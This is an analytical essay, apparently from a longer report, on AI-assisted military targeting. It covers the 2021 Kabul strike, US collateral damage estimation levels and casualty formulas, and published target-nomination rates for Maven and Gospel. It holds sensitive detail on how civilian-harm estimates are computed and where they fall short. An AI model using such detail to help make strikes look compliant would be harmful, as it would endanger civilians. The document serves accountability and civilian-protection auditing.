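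What an analyst can learn about one building is limited by how often a satellite passes overhead. If a satellite takes a clear picture every morning, an analyst can go through six months of pictures in an afternoon and see new construction, parked trucks or a market that sets up on Mondays. But the pictures are all taken at about the same hour, so they miss the nights and most visits that last only an hour.

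Phone location records can reach back months and cover nights and interiors, but they track handsets. Flynn and colleagues warn that intercepted signals can locate a target, and video can follow one, without identifying the person. Planners also use phone data to estimate how many people are in an area, which is part of the damage estimate. Toddlers don't carry phones, a family may share one, and people in a war zone switch theirs off or can't charge them, so a house where no phones are detected may still be full of people.

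Automated tracking saves the hours an analyst spends staring at a yard where nothing moves, which Cartwright called "Death TV". In 2012, RAND thought such software was promising but not ready. By 2026, according to CSIS, language models in the Maven system could look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. For a week of video of the concrete building, this might replace 168 hours of watching with a few hours of reviewing clips, but recording the video would still take a week.

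The software can work only with what the camera recorded. If it fails to detect a child under an awning, the analyst gets no clip of the child. If it loses a white car behind a warehouse and picks up a different one on the other side, the log will show the two cars' movements as a single journey. An auditor should find out whether anyone sampled the footage that the software left out, especially if the tool that nominated the building also chose the clips.

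### The Kabul strike of August 29, 2021

On August 26, 2021, while American forces were evacuating people from Kabul, the local branch of ISIS attacked the airport and killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. The Americans expected more attacks. In the 36 hours before the strike of August 29, leaders at the airport and in the strike cell received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about threats, some of them conflicting. A white Toyota Corolla appeared repeatedly in this intelligence. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, gave this account and the following timeline in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021).

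The strongest lead was a compound that intelligence linked to ISIS planners, and as many as six Reapers watched it on the morning of the 29th. A white Corolla arrived at 8:52. Two men got out, and a man at the compound gave them a bag. Drones then followed the car as it picked up a third man with a bag at 9:05 and reached another compound at 9:35, where the men went inside. The military later learned that this compound included an office of Nutrition and Education International, an aid organization.

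At 11:19 the men unloaded bags and jugs from the trunk. Around then, the Americans received a report that an ISIS cell leader was dropping off supplies in Kabul, which seemed to match what they were seeing. After a stop at an office building, the car returned to the aid organization's compound at 2:00, and men loaded the trunk with things the watchers took for explosives. The car left at 3:47, and the driver dropped off his passengers one at a time. At 4:51 he backed into a courtyard about three kilometers from the airport. A Hellfire missile hit the car at 4:53.

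The strike killed three men and seven children, the youngest of them two years old. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, died with three of his children and a cousin, according to CIVIC, an organization that campaigns to protect civilians in war. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that the car had posed no risk to American forces and that the military never found the Corolla that the intelligence had described.

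McKenzie insisted that this "was not a rushed strike", because the cell had watched the car for eight hours. In the same briefing he said that there had been no time to develop a pattern of life. Both statements can be true, because eight hours is far too short to learn someone's routine, even if it is a long time to follow a car. Even if all six drones had stayed with the Corolla, the 48 sensor-hours would have covered only one working day. Nobody had seen what Ahmadi did on other days, and with an attack apparently hours away, the cell may have been unable to keep watching to find out.

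The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then reconstructed the strike and interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had taken part directly. His report is secret, but he briefed reporters and released a one-page summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). He found no violation of law and blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. By confirmation bias he meant fitting each new piece of information to one assumption without considering other explanations. He concluded that the mistaken assessment was based mainly on how the cell interpreted the car's movements over the eight hours.

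Said's team also found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch. The strike cell didn't notice the child. Said told reporters that the child was "100% not obvious" and that an observer would have had to be looking for one, according to Stars and Stripes. Officials took the large fireball after the strike as proof that the car had carried explosives, but later analysis pointed to a propane tank.

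Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reported that the investigator's team worked from the same data and intelligence as the strike cell. The team did not need another drone flight to find the child. The investigator said in Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* that the difference was time, since he had weeks to study the data and the cell had hours. The reviewers also already knew that the car was harmless, which makes clues much easier to spot.

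Other people saw signs of the mistake sooner. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023) reports that Central Command had begun its own investigation and that the New York Times sued to obtain 66 partly redacted pages of it. According to those pages, as Truthout's *Report Reveals US Lied About Afghan Civilians Killed in 2021 Drone Strike* recounts, analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and concluded within three hours that at least three children had died. Meanwhile, officials were saying that they had no indications of civilian harm. The analysts evidently could recognize signs of children quickly once they were examining possible harm to civilians.

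Said warned reporters not to generalize from a "very unique" strike made under pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his own account raises doubts about the whole method. Evidence from other strikes mostly supports the critics. Airwars describes a May 2017 strike prompted by a vehicle's speed, in which reviewers of the video soon identified the dead as children. At the sites visited for Khan's investigation, misidentification was just as frequent in strikes planned far in advance, so a shortage of time can't be the whole explanation.

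### When watching counts as a check

An observation should change an analyst's mind only to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than under another. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × P(observation if hostile) / P(observation if innocent)

In a hypothetical case, a team puts the odds that a certain car carries a bomb at 1 to 20, or about 5 percent. Over the day it sees the driver collect a bag, unload jugs, load packages, drop off passengers and park in a courtyard. If the team assumes a bomber is twice as likely to do each of these things, it doubles the odds five times to get 32 to 20, or about 62 percent. But if a man running errands for an aid group would do each of them just as often, each multiplier should be 1 and the estimate should stay at about 5 percent. More hours of watching would bring more sightings of the same kind, which would make the team more certain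 without giving it any evidence about the bomb.

To avoid this, the watchers have to look for evidence against the nomination, as a desk analyst should. In Kabul, the most useful place to look was probably the compound where the car stopped at 9:35. The car spent more than three and a half hours there over two visits, and the cell had over seven hours before the strike to find out who used the building. That may have been hard during an evacuation, and American databases might not have listed the office. But this was desk work for an analyst, and the answer would have given the bags and the passengers an ordinary explanation.

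Said recommended procedures against confirmation bias, wider sharing of information during an operation so that more people could consider other explanations for what they were seeing, and a review of how strike cells check for civilians. Assigning one analyst to argue for the innocent explanation throughout the Kabul surveillance would have added eight analyst-hours. That analyst would need access to the raw video and the authority to interrupt, and the log should include the analyst's findings. A week of entries that all support the nomination ought to worry an auditor, because a week in any building where people live or work includes plenty of activity unrelated to weapons.

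## Collateral damage estimation: what is calculated and what must be looked at

Much of what analysts learn by watching a neighborhood goes into the damage estimate as a single number for each building, the count of people likely to be inside. The rest of the estimate covers how far the weapon's fragments fly, how much blast a wall can take and how far from the aimpoint the weapon might land. Software can supply most of these weapon figures in seconds, but it can't determine who is indoors.

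The fullest public account of the American procedure is a 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which they have since replaced. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites an edition dated July 31, 2024, whose text doesn't appear to be public. The structure has probably survived, because the five levels of analysis still have their 2015 names and the school's statement of the course's purpose matches the 2015 edition in both wording and cited page number. Individual thresholds may have changed. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands use the same course material, as does a NATO center in Britain.

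### Five questions

Under the 2015 instruction, a staff must answer five questions before it attacks any target:

1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected places or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, reduce the damage and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
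5. Would that harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

Other staff answer the first question, and the estimator stops if they haven't identified the target. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs acknowledge that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The commander answers the fifth question by judgment, since it has no formula, and the estimator answers the second, third and fourth.

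### Five levels

The estimator draws a circle around the target. Its radius, called the collateral effects radius, combines the reach of the weapon's effects with an allowance for errors in aiming and in locating the target. If the circle contains no civilian objects, the estimate is "low" and the work ends. Otherwise the estimator goes to the next level, which uses a smaller circle because it restricts the weapon further.

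The tables of official radii are not public. Slides published by the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War (ISMLLW) include a teaching diagram with a circle for each of the first four levels. The table below uses the diagram's distances to give a sense of scale.

| Level | Radius in the diagram | What the estimator adds | Restriction if the result is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | 500 m | The target's outline and use, nearby civilian objects, chemical and flood hazards | Nearly any conventional weapon |
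| 2. General | 200 m | A choice between single-warhead and cluster weapons | Guided weapons only |
| 3. Weaponeering | 100 m | A particular warhead and fuze, and the distance to the nearest civilian object | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 4. Refined | 20 m | The construction of nearby buildings | The warhead must normally explode underground or inside the target |
| 5. Casualty | Level 3 or 4 radius | Floor areas, people per unit of area, a casualty factor | Often a time of day |

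The Joint Chiefs call level 1 the most important and complex step. It has eight parts, including a check that the target is valid under the rules of engagement and a search of recent images for anything civilian in the circle. In a hypothetical town with 1,000 buildings per square kilometer, the level 1 circle would contain about 785 buildings, and the circles for the next three levels would contain about 126, 31 and 1. Examining all 785 buildings for one minute each would take an analyst about 13 hours. But the nearest civilian object usually determines the result at the later levels, so the analyst can concentrate on nearby buildings. Examining the 31 buildings within 100 meters for five minutes each would take about two and a half hours.

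Level 4 requires the analyst to judge what the neighboring buildings are made of, which the Joint Chiefs describe as "time consuming and intelligence intensive". If the analyst can't tell, the tables include an average value for an unknown structure. Some targets also need outside specialists. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency has to model any chemical cloud the attack could release, and a naval office assesses the flooding from a dam. The turnaround times for these assessments don't appear to be public.

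"Low" means different things at different levels. At levels 1 to 3, it means that a person in a summer uniform standing in the open outside the circle has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. At level 4, it means less than 1 percent structural damage to nearby buildings from blast, assuming civilians are indoors. At level 5, it means that estimated casualties don't exceed a cutoff set for the operation. With a cutoff of ten, an attack that planners expect to kill or injure ten civilians is "CDE 5 Low". An auditor who reads that a strike had a low collateral damage estimate also needs to know the level and, for level 5, the cutoff.

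There may be no cutoff for civilian casualties, because the Pentagon removed that value from its doctrine in 2018, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch objected that without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable.

### What the procedure leaves out

The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that the method assumes the weapon works and the crew delivers it as planned, and that it leaves out people walking or driving past whose presence nobody could reasonably predict. They also note that the radii assume rolling ground with soft soil, and that the effects can reach significantly farther on flat, open ground. Researchers had not characterized the debris that a blast throws out, although forces had found it to be a significant hazard in operations.

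The procedure also leaves out secondary explosions, such as stored ammunition going off when the bomb hits. This matters a great deal for the concrete building that software nominated as a weapons store. If the nomination is right, the building may explode with far more force than the bomb, and the estimate of harm to the neighbors will be too low. The estimate is more accurate if the nomination is wrong and the building contains irrigation pipe, but then nobody should attack it.

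These gaps have proved hard to close. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Activities of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2025) describes a working group that met late in fiscal year 2024 and was still trying to address secondary explosions and passing civilians.

The Joint Chiefs require no formal estimate for attacks with tank guns, machine guns, or cannon and rockets fired directly from aircraft, up to a caliber of 105 millimeters. Commanders must still weigh the risk to civilians under the law of war, but if the file of a gunship attack has no estimate, that doesn't show that the staff broke this rule.

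### Training and time per estimate

The qualification course takes five days and about 40 hours, including 18.5 hours of lectures and 12 of practical work. Students must score at least 80 percent on each of two exams, and the Joint Targeting School requires anyone who fails either one to repeat the whole course. A full class of 30 uses about 1,200 student-hours. Under the 2015 rules, graduates then had to produce correct estimates under supervision in their own unit before working alone, and had to recertify if they went a year without making an estimate.

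In the Joint Staff's 2009 version of the course, practical exercises took up only 8 of the 40 hours. The training is short by military standards. A command that lacks estimators can train 30 more in a week, whereas a shortage of drones or of people who know the town takes much longer to fix.

Nobody appears to have published how long a real estimate takes for either a planned or an urgent strike. The closest figures come from the Joint Targeting School, which schedules 28 classroom exercises in 11.5 hours, or about 25 minutes each. Students presumably receive the images and target details with each exercise. For the practical exam, the school allows 90 minutes with an electronic worksheet and 105 with a calculator, so it seems to expect that automating the arithmetic saves about 14 percent of the time. Students spend the rest reading images, measuring distances and choosing the right table,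 although other software can help with those tasks.

For a planned strike, it is reasonable to assume half an hour for a target in open country and three hours for one in a town. The town figure is the classroom time plus the two and a half hours for nearby buildings. Neither figure includes time for outside specialists or new observation.

For urgent strikes, the Joint Chiefs allow a "field" estimate by an aircrew, a forward observer or a controller who directs aircraft from the ground. It is usually spoken, and the Joint Chiefs call it a "degraded mode" that can increase the risk. They ask commanders to have the estimate documented and to make sure somebody in the approval chain is a certified analyst. Level 4 analysis isn't normally allowed in the field. The Joint Chiefs also warn staffs not to use the procedure as the sole reason for delaying an attack on a lawful target. An auditor of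 an urgent strike may therefore find only a one-line log entry and no worksheet.

### A casualty estimate with round numbers

At level 5, the estimator calculates the casualties in each affected building as

casualties = (affected floor area / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The affected floor area is length times width times the number of floors, multiplied by the fraction of the building inside the circle. The casualty factor has only two values. For a guided weapon, it is 1.0 for people outdoors or in a building that is at least partly in the inner half of the circle, and 0.25 for people in a building that only the outer half touches.

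Suppose an apartment block next to the concrete building measures 100 by 50 feet and has two floors, for a total of 10,000 square feet. Half of it is in the outer part of the circle, so the affected area is 5,000 square feet. The command's table gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night. The estimate is

5 × 4 × 0.25 = 5 casualties

A spreadsheet does this instantly, and a person with a calculator needs a few seconds. Now suppose the bomb, the block and the circle stay the same and only the number of residents changes. The cutoff in this example is ten.

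| People in the block | People per 1,000 sq ft | Estimated casualties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Low |
| 40 | 4 | 5 | Low |
| 80 | 8 | 10 | Low |
| 120 | 12 | 15 | High |

If relatives from a bombed district have moved in and each apartment now houses three families, the true figure is 15. The strike would then need approval from the Secretary of Defense or the president, unless they had delegated that authority. An estimator using the standard table would still get 5, and the local commander could approve the strike.

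The floor area is really a substitute for a head count. If *P* people are spread evenly over a floor area *A*, there are 1,000*P*/*A* of them per 1,000 square feet. With *f* as the fraction affected and *c* as the casualty factor, the formula becomes

(*Af*/1,000) × (1,000*P*/*A*) × *c* = *P* × *f* × *c*

The area cancels out, so an estimator who knows that 40 people live in the block can multiply 40 by 0.5 and 0.25 without measuring the building. Any percentage error in the number of people produces the same percentage error in the result, before rounding. The casualty factor, however, can change sharply with a small difference in position. If one corner of the block extends a foot into the inner half of the circle, the factor rises from 0.25 to 1.0 and the estimate rises from 5 to 20.

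When nobody has counted the people in a building, the estimator uses a table of typical population densities for building types such as houses, schools and warehouses, with separate columns for day, night and special events. The Joint Chiefs base these densities on cultural norms for what people do in such buildings. The publicly released form omits the figures. A staff with better intelligence may replace the typical value, but the refined estimate is valid only while the staff keeps its identification and pattern-of-life information up to date.

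Timing alone can greatly change the casualty estimate. In a training example set in Libya, the ISMLLW slides list an estimate of 250 casualties by day and 12 by night for the same headquarters and the same type of bomb. The planner's solution is to attack only at night. This depends on people going home at night, which they may have stopped doing if they use the building as a shelter.

People inside the target are easier to miss. The estimator enters them on the worksheet if the building is "dual-use", meaning that it also serves civilians or civilians work there. The estimator then counts everyone inside as a civilian casualty unless there is more specific intelligence. Known human shields are also counted. But if the staff believes the concrete building is only a weapons store, and nobody has discovered the family behind the loading door, the estimate does not include the family.

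### Lookups and observation

Much of this work suits software. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, the American targeting program can locate a target, match a weapon to it, measure its coordinates and estimate the damage. In its 2025 report, DOT&E describes these tools as supporting operations at the speed and scale of a major war. The program can find the right radius, draw the circle and do the arithmetic faster and more reliably than a tired analyst.

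It can also compare the target with the no-strike list in moments. American staffs keep this list in a database and can display it as a map layer. They start the list by searching for category codes, such as those for hospitals, schools and embassies. The Joint Chiefs require staffs to check every target against the latest list before an attack, and to compare the target and no-strike lists whenever either changes.

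The list itself may contain errors. The Joint Chiefs direct the Defense Intelligence Agency to look for duplicate entries, wrong category codes and places recorded at the coordinates of the city center. If an analyst recorded a clinic at the city center, a search around its real location won't find it. Reviewers missed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in much the same way. The list is especially likely to have gaps in small towns, because the default order for preparing entries puts national capitals first and places with fewer than 20,000 people last.

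The Joint Staff said in 2009 that commands updated and distributed the list daily. Under the 2015 instruction, the frequency should suit the tempo of operations. Even a daily update doesn't mean that anyone has looked at a particular building recently. Information about new protected places comes from aid organizations, allies, embassies and other parts of the government, and the Joint Chiefs expect some of it to arrive by phone, fax or email. A school that opened in a rented house last month will be on the list only if somebody reported it and somebody else entered it.

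Estimators are therefore supposed to search the images for civilian objects that aren't on the list. The images should be no more than 90 days old, but an estimator who has only older ones may proceed after telling the commander about the added risk.

Software can speed up the measuring, table lookups and list comparisons, which might cut a three-hour estimate to one hour. It can also flag a building whose shape has changed between two images. Somebody still needs current evidence about who is inside, how neighboring buildings are used and whether the list has missed anything. Even the approved American program needs a person to supply its inputs. In 2021, Defense Daily quoted Central Command as saying that such systems "require direct input from trained analysts".

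### Occupancy estimates from phone use

Counting people in every building takes so much surveillance that staffs look for shortcuts. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Israeli officers in Gaza often estimated the number of civilians in a building from phone use in the wider neighborhood, instead of watching the building. The Israeli military acknowledged to the newspaper that it had changed its rules of engagement after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, but said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. That response does not establish how accurate the estimates were.

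Averaging over a neighborhood could mislead a staff even if everyone carried a working phone. In a hypothetical neighborhood of 200 buildings with 50 residents each, phone activity falls to 20 percent of its old level, and the staff correctly concludes that 2,000 of the 10,000 residents remain. If the staff applies the same percentage to every building, it expects ten people in each. But if the 2,000 have gathered in the 20 sturdiest buildings, those hold 100 people each and the other 180 are empty, so the estimate is wrong for every building even though the total is right.

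The staff would underestimate the number of people in the occupied buildings by a factor of ten and overestimate it in the empty ones. These errors would cancel out in a neighborhood average, but not in the estimate for a single building that the staff attacks. War makes this kind of crowding likely, as it did at Tokhar. A neighborhood average can help a staff decide where to send a drone first, but estimating the casualties from one strike requires evidence about the building to be struck.

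### How well estimates match outcomes

No public study appears to compare predicted and actual casualties strike by strike. In 2010, a study for the Joint Staff called for real-world data to validate the process. Larry Lewis of CNA and his co-authors repeated the call in 2018, writing that the process had "never been calibrated with real world data". They pointed out that the estimates could be too high or too low. If the method overestimates casualties in some situations, correcting it would give commanders more freedom to act.

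Lewis told Defense Daily in 2021 that very little had happened since, because nobody had responsibility or money for the work. He also described a systematic problem in which strikes on buildings caused civilian casualties that the approval process had not anticipated. When asked how well the main estimation software reduced casualties, he replied, "we don't really have an answer".

According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon says that the process is rigorous and that the department routinely updates it with analysis of weapons and strikes. There is good evidence for the claim about weapons. NSWCDD (2021), a US Navy weapons laboratory, described eight bomb tests in under a year to improve the data, including one in which engineers set off a 500-pound bomb beneath a 2,500-square-foot concrete-block building. Such tests can make the radii more accurate, but they can't improve the estimate of how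 many people are in an apartment block at night.

A strike in West Mosul on March 17, 2017, shows how wrong the occupancy figure can be. Two ISIS snipers on the second floor of a building in the al-Jadidah neighborhood were firing on Iraqi troops within 65 meters. An American aircraft dropped a guided bomb with a delayed fuze. According to the Pentagon's investigation, the bomb killed the snipers and set off explosives that ISIS had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had kept video drones from watching the building for the previous two days.

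The officer who approved the strike, Brigadier General John Richardson, said planners had not made even an informal damage estimate. He attributed this to the immediate threat and to pattern-of-life information that had indicated a low probability of civilians in the building. The investigating officer, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, concluded that Richardson would not have approved the attack if he had known how many people were inside. John Emery, a scholar who studies damage estimation, called the failure to do a proper estimate negligent and argued that civilians were foreseeable in a dense city.

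Emery is right that an estimate would have made somebody enter a number for the people inside. But with the information the staff had, that number might well have been close to zero, and the procedure excludes secondary explosions. The staff needed a recent look at the building, or someone who knew where the neighbors were sheltering, to get a different answer. The choice of weapon was also narrower than the procedure's third question implies. Smaller bombs and low-collateral versions existed, but the strike director said his cell normally reserved the low-collateral ones for strikes on schools, mosques, hospitals and similar places.

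To calibrate the method, analysts would also need a fuller count of the dead and injured than official records provide. If they tested it against the official figures alone, many estimates would look accurate or even too high. They would need to include reports from hospitals, families and local investigators, and to sample strikes where the estimate was zero and no harm was reported.

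## Nomination rates and the staff that full checking would need

Whether a staff can identify and watch every target and estimate damage for each one depends on how fast nominations arrive. Published rates run from 50 a year to 1,000 an hour, but they count different things. Software may detect thousands of objects in a day and nominate a few hundred. Officers may approve some of those, and crews may strike fewer still. Some of the best-known figures describe what a system could do, or what a general hopes it will do, rather than what it has done.

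### Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Gospel, an Israeli system that nominates buildings as targets, reportedly produces up to 100 targets a day, whereas human analysts used to find about 50 a year. *Algorithmic targeting* (Ismailovic, 2025) takes both figures from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian investigative outlet. Assuming 100 targets every day gives a 730-fold increase, which compares the software's maximum output with the analysts' average. The older figure is close to Tal Mimran's estimate that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. That is 60 to 120 officer-days per target, so producing 100 a day by hand would take 6,000 to 12,000 officers.

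Israel struck targets much faster than Gospel reportedly nominated them. Its military said it hit more than 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war in Gaza, or about 430 a day. At the reported 100 a day, Gospel would have supplied at most 3,500 of them. The rest presumably came from existing lists, other software and troops reporting what they saw. Ismailovic accepts that the destruction might have been the same without AI. Lavender, which nominates people, listed 37,000 potential targets in the first weeks of the war, but that is a running total, not a daily rate.

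The closest figure to a measured nomination rate for an American staff comes from the war in Ukraine. *Project Maven* (2026), a history of the program by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began using Maven in 2022 to find Russian targets for the Ukrainians. The corps called them "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia, and the packages often gave an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, reports that the corps sent the Ukrainians 70 targets on some days and 267 on its record day. The review doesn't report how many people prepared the targets or how many the Ukrainians rejected.

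The public figures for the 2026 war with Iran are counts of strikes. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters on March 2 that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Department of War's transcript of the briefing, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. Caine also said the attack followed months and in some cases years of planning, so most of the nominations behind those strikes were probably much older than a day.

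The rate then fell. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that Central Command had struck nearly 2,000 targets in just under 100 hours, which leaves about 300 a day after the first day. The total reached 5,500 by March 11, according to a Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, so the command averaged about 500 a day in that week. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 11,000 by March 28, which works out to about 380 a day over the 29 days.

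CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no earlier figure for comparison. Taken literally, this would mean American forces could once strike only about 100 targets a day. Yet according to the U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003), coalition aircraft flew nearly 1,000 strike sorties on March 21, 2003. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, which may hit several targets or none, so the two counts aren't strictly comparable. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, made a more modest comparison, saying the first 24 hours were nearly double the scale of the 2003 opening, according to the Nigerian magazine Tell. Perhaps "tenfold" describes how fast staffs can prepare targets, which a count of strikes doesn't measure.

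Manson also told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterward. This matches the fivefold gain that an anonymous official credited to language models in her book. Both figures come from Manson's reporting and may be the same claim in two forms. It isn't clear what "processing" a target involves. American forces struck about 380 targets a day in Iran, so either they used a small part of that capacity or Maven processed many more targets than they struck.

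### Scarlet Dragon and "1,000 an hour"

The claims about small teams come from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps began in late 2020 and used to develop the Maven Smart System. Troops practice finding possible targets, identifying them, filtering out those they may not lawfully attack, ranking the rest and assigning them to units. They start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military with Project Maven* (2024) quotes a Bloomberg feature that describes one early shot, at a tank, as the first time American soldiers struck a target that an AI program had located and identified.

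Some of the most impressive results measure how quickly data moves. In the first exercise, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in satellite images of the Army's own base, and passing the target to a Marine missile unit took 743 minutes. By 2024 this "digital target pass" took less than a minute, a general from the corps said in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Nobody in the exercise had to find out who owned the target or whether a family lived there, so the exercise is little guide to how long a check takes.

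Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that one targeting cell had cut the time between sensing a target and attacking it from hours to minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). Cooper said of the Iran war that AI could reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. Neither said how many people were involved or what checks they made in that time.

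The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the corps developed Maven. Probasco wrote that the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". It is unclear from this wording whether all 2,000 worked in the cell or some supported it from elsewhere. If some did, a fair comparison should also count the people who support the 20, such as analysts at other agencies and staff at the 21 or more companies that worked on the software.

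Later versions of the claim are firmer. Army Times reported that the 20 soldiers "managed the same workload", and Whitworth said they could "match and even exceed" the earlier cell. CSET, the Georgetown University research center that published Probasco's study, cited it in a later report as support for saying that the small team accomplished what had required 2,000 people. These repetitions don't add evidence. Probasco chose not to publish operational details of a system in use, so outsiders can't tell how the corps measured performance or whether it penalized wrong identifications.

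The figure of 1,000 an hour comes from the same study, where it is a goal for decisions, not a measurement of how many targets Maven produces. Probasco wrote that Army leaders hoped to use Maven to meet "a new vision" in which firing units make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as choose them. Probasco doesn't say that 20 people would make them. Whitworth repeated the figure in May 2025, still as a vision. Army Times wrote in its headline that the system may let small teams "probe 1,000 targets per hour", but the article itself describes an ultimate goal of 1,000 tactical decisions.

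In 2024 an American officer told Bloomberg that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. This is his own estimate of his top speed, which he may not have been able to sustain for a whole shift.

| Published figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 a year | +972 Magazine, cited by Ismailovic | Targets found by human analysts |
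| Up to 100 a day | +972 Magazine, cited by Ismailovic | Nominations by Gospel |
| About 430 a day for 35 days | Israeli military, cited by Ismailovic | Targets struck |
| 70 on some days, 267 on the record day | Manson, cited by Kraus | Nominations passed to Ukraine |
| 80 an hour, against 30 without Maven | One US officer, to Bloomberg | Approvals, by his own estimate |
| More than 1,000 in 24 hours | General Caine, Department of War | Targets struck |
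| About 380 a day for 29 days | CENTCOM | Targets struck |
| 1,000 a day, later 5,000 | Manson, to GZERO Media | Capacity to "process" targets |
| Ten times faster, then five times more | Anonymous official, cited by CSIS | Speed of targeting, undefined |
| 20 people in place of 2,000 | Probasco | Staff in exercises |
| 1,000 an hour | Army leaders, cited by Probasco | Decisions, as a goal |

None of these figures is a count of independent checks. The share of nominations that reviewers reject would also be informative, but no military appears to publish it. In an interview with Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson argues that outsiders could judge the vetting only if the military disclosed how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target.

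### Seconds per decision

An officer who signs off on 80 targets an hour has 45 seconds for each, compared with two minutes at 30 an hour. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. This calculation is hypothetical because it combines a staff size and a goal that Probasco gives separately. If an analyst and a lawyer both had to look at every target and split that time equally, each would have 36 seconds.

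Twenty officers who each sign 80 approvals an hour, or one every 45 seconds, could sign 1,600 an hour. That is well above the Army's goal, so signing speed doesn't limit a staff. In 45 seconds a reviewer can read a short summary and look at one image, which might be enough for a rocket launcher in an open field. The reviewer doesn't have time to open a second database, trace a report to its source or ask for a new picture.

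If the number of targets stays the same, cutting staff a hundredfold also cuts the human time per target a hundredfold. With 2,000 people on eight-hour shifts and 1,000 targets a day, each target could get 16 hours of staff time. With 20 people, it could get 9.6 minutes. Some of the lost time was surely wasted, since Drew Cukor, Maven's first director, put the share spent on gathering data at 97 percent. But removing all of that would still leave about 29 minutes per target, three times what 20 people have. Either the 2003 staff did a lot of work other than targeting, or the smaller team also spends less time analyzing each target.

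Some of the human judgment may have moved into the software. Manson told Hendrix that people used to be involved at six points in the corps's decision process and that, by her reporting in 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing them at three. If so, the designers would have intended people to spend less time on each target, but that would not show whether anyone checks the computers' work against other evidence.

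### A budget for 1,000 nominations a day

Suppose that software makes 1,000 nominations a day and that each one needs 2.5 analyst-hours and 24 sensor-hours to check. All three numbers are assumptions. With *N* nominations a day, *a* analyst-hours each, *s* sensor-hours each and *k* targets in each camera's view, a staff on eight-hour shifts needs

people on duty each day = *N* × *a* / 8

continuous orbits = *N* × *s* / (24 × *k*)

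The analysts' work comes to 2,500 hours a day, or about 313 people working eight-hour shifts. More are needed to cover days off. In RAND's figures for video crews, 30 analysts fill 21 eight-hour positions a day, and the same ratio would raise 313 on duty to about 450 on the payroll. If no two targets share a camera view, the checking would also require 1,000 orbits.

A large headquarters could find 450 analysts, at least for a while, but not 1,000 orbits. The US Air Force was flying just over 50 orbits at the end of 2011, near the height of its drone campaigns. At four Reapers per orbit, 1,000 orbits would need 4,000 aircraft, which would cost about $53.5 billion at the prices RAND used. The orbits would also need 192,000 people at RAND's maximum of 192 per orbit, more than half the active-duty Air Force.

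If only 20 people are available, they have a total of 160 hours a day. They can check 64 nominations to the assumed standard and leave 936 unchecked, or spend 9.6 minutes on each of the 1,000. They can also sort the nominations first and spend more time on the doubtful ones, though a one-minute look at each would take almost 17 of the 160 hours.

The 2.5 analyst-hours are probably too few. The Joint Chiefs' timetable for vetting implies about four hours per target for one agency, if that agency puts one analyst on the batch full time. A damage estimate takes about 25 minutes in the classroom. Together these come to roughly 4.4 hours, not counting the time spent watching video. RAND found that three or four people work a video shift in practice. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson 2026), Manson gives an example of five people watching one screen all day. With three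 people, 24 hours of live watching adds 72 analyst-hours.

The table changes one part of the budget at a time, except where noted, and rounds the number of people up to the next whole number.

| Case | Analyst-hours a day | People on duty each day | Orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 2,500 | 313 | 1,000 |
| 100 nominations a day, Gospel's reported maximum | 250 | 32 | 100 |
| 267 a day, the record for Ukraine | 668 | 84 | 267 |
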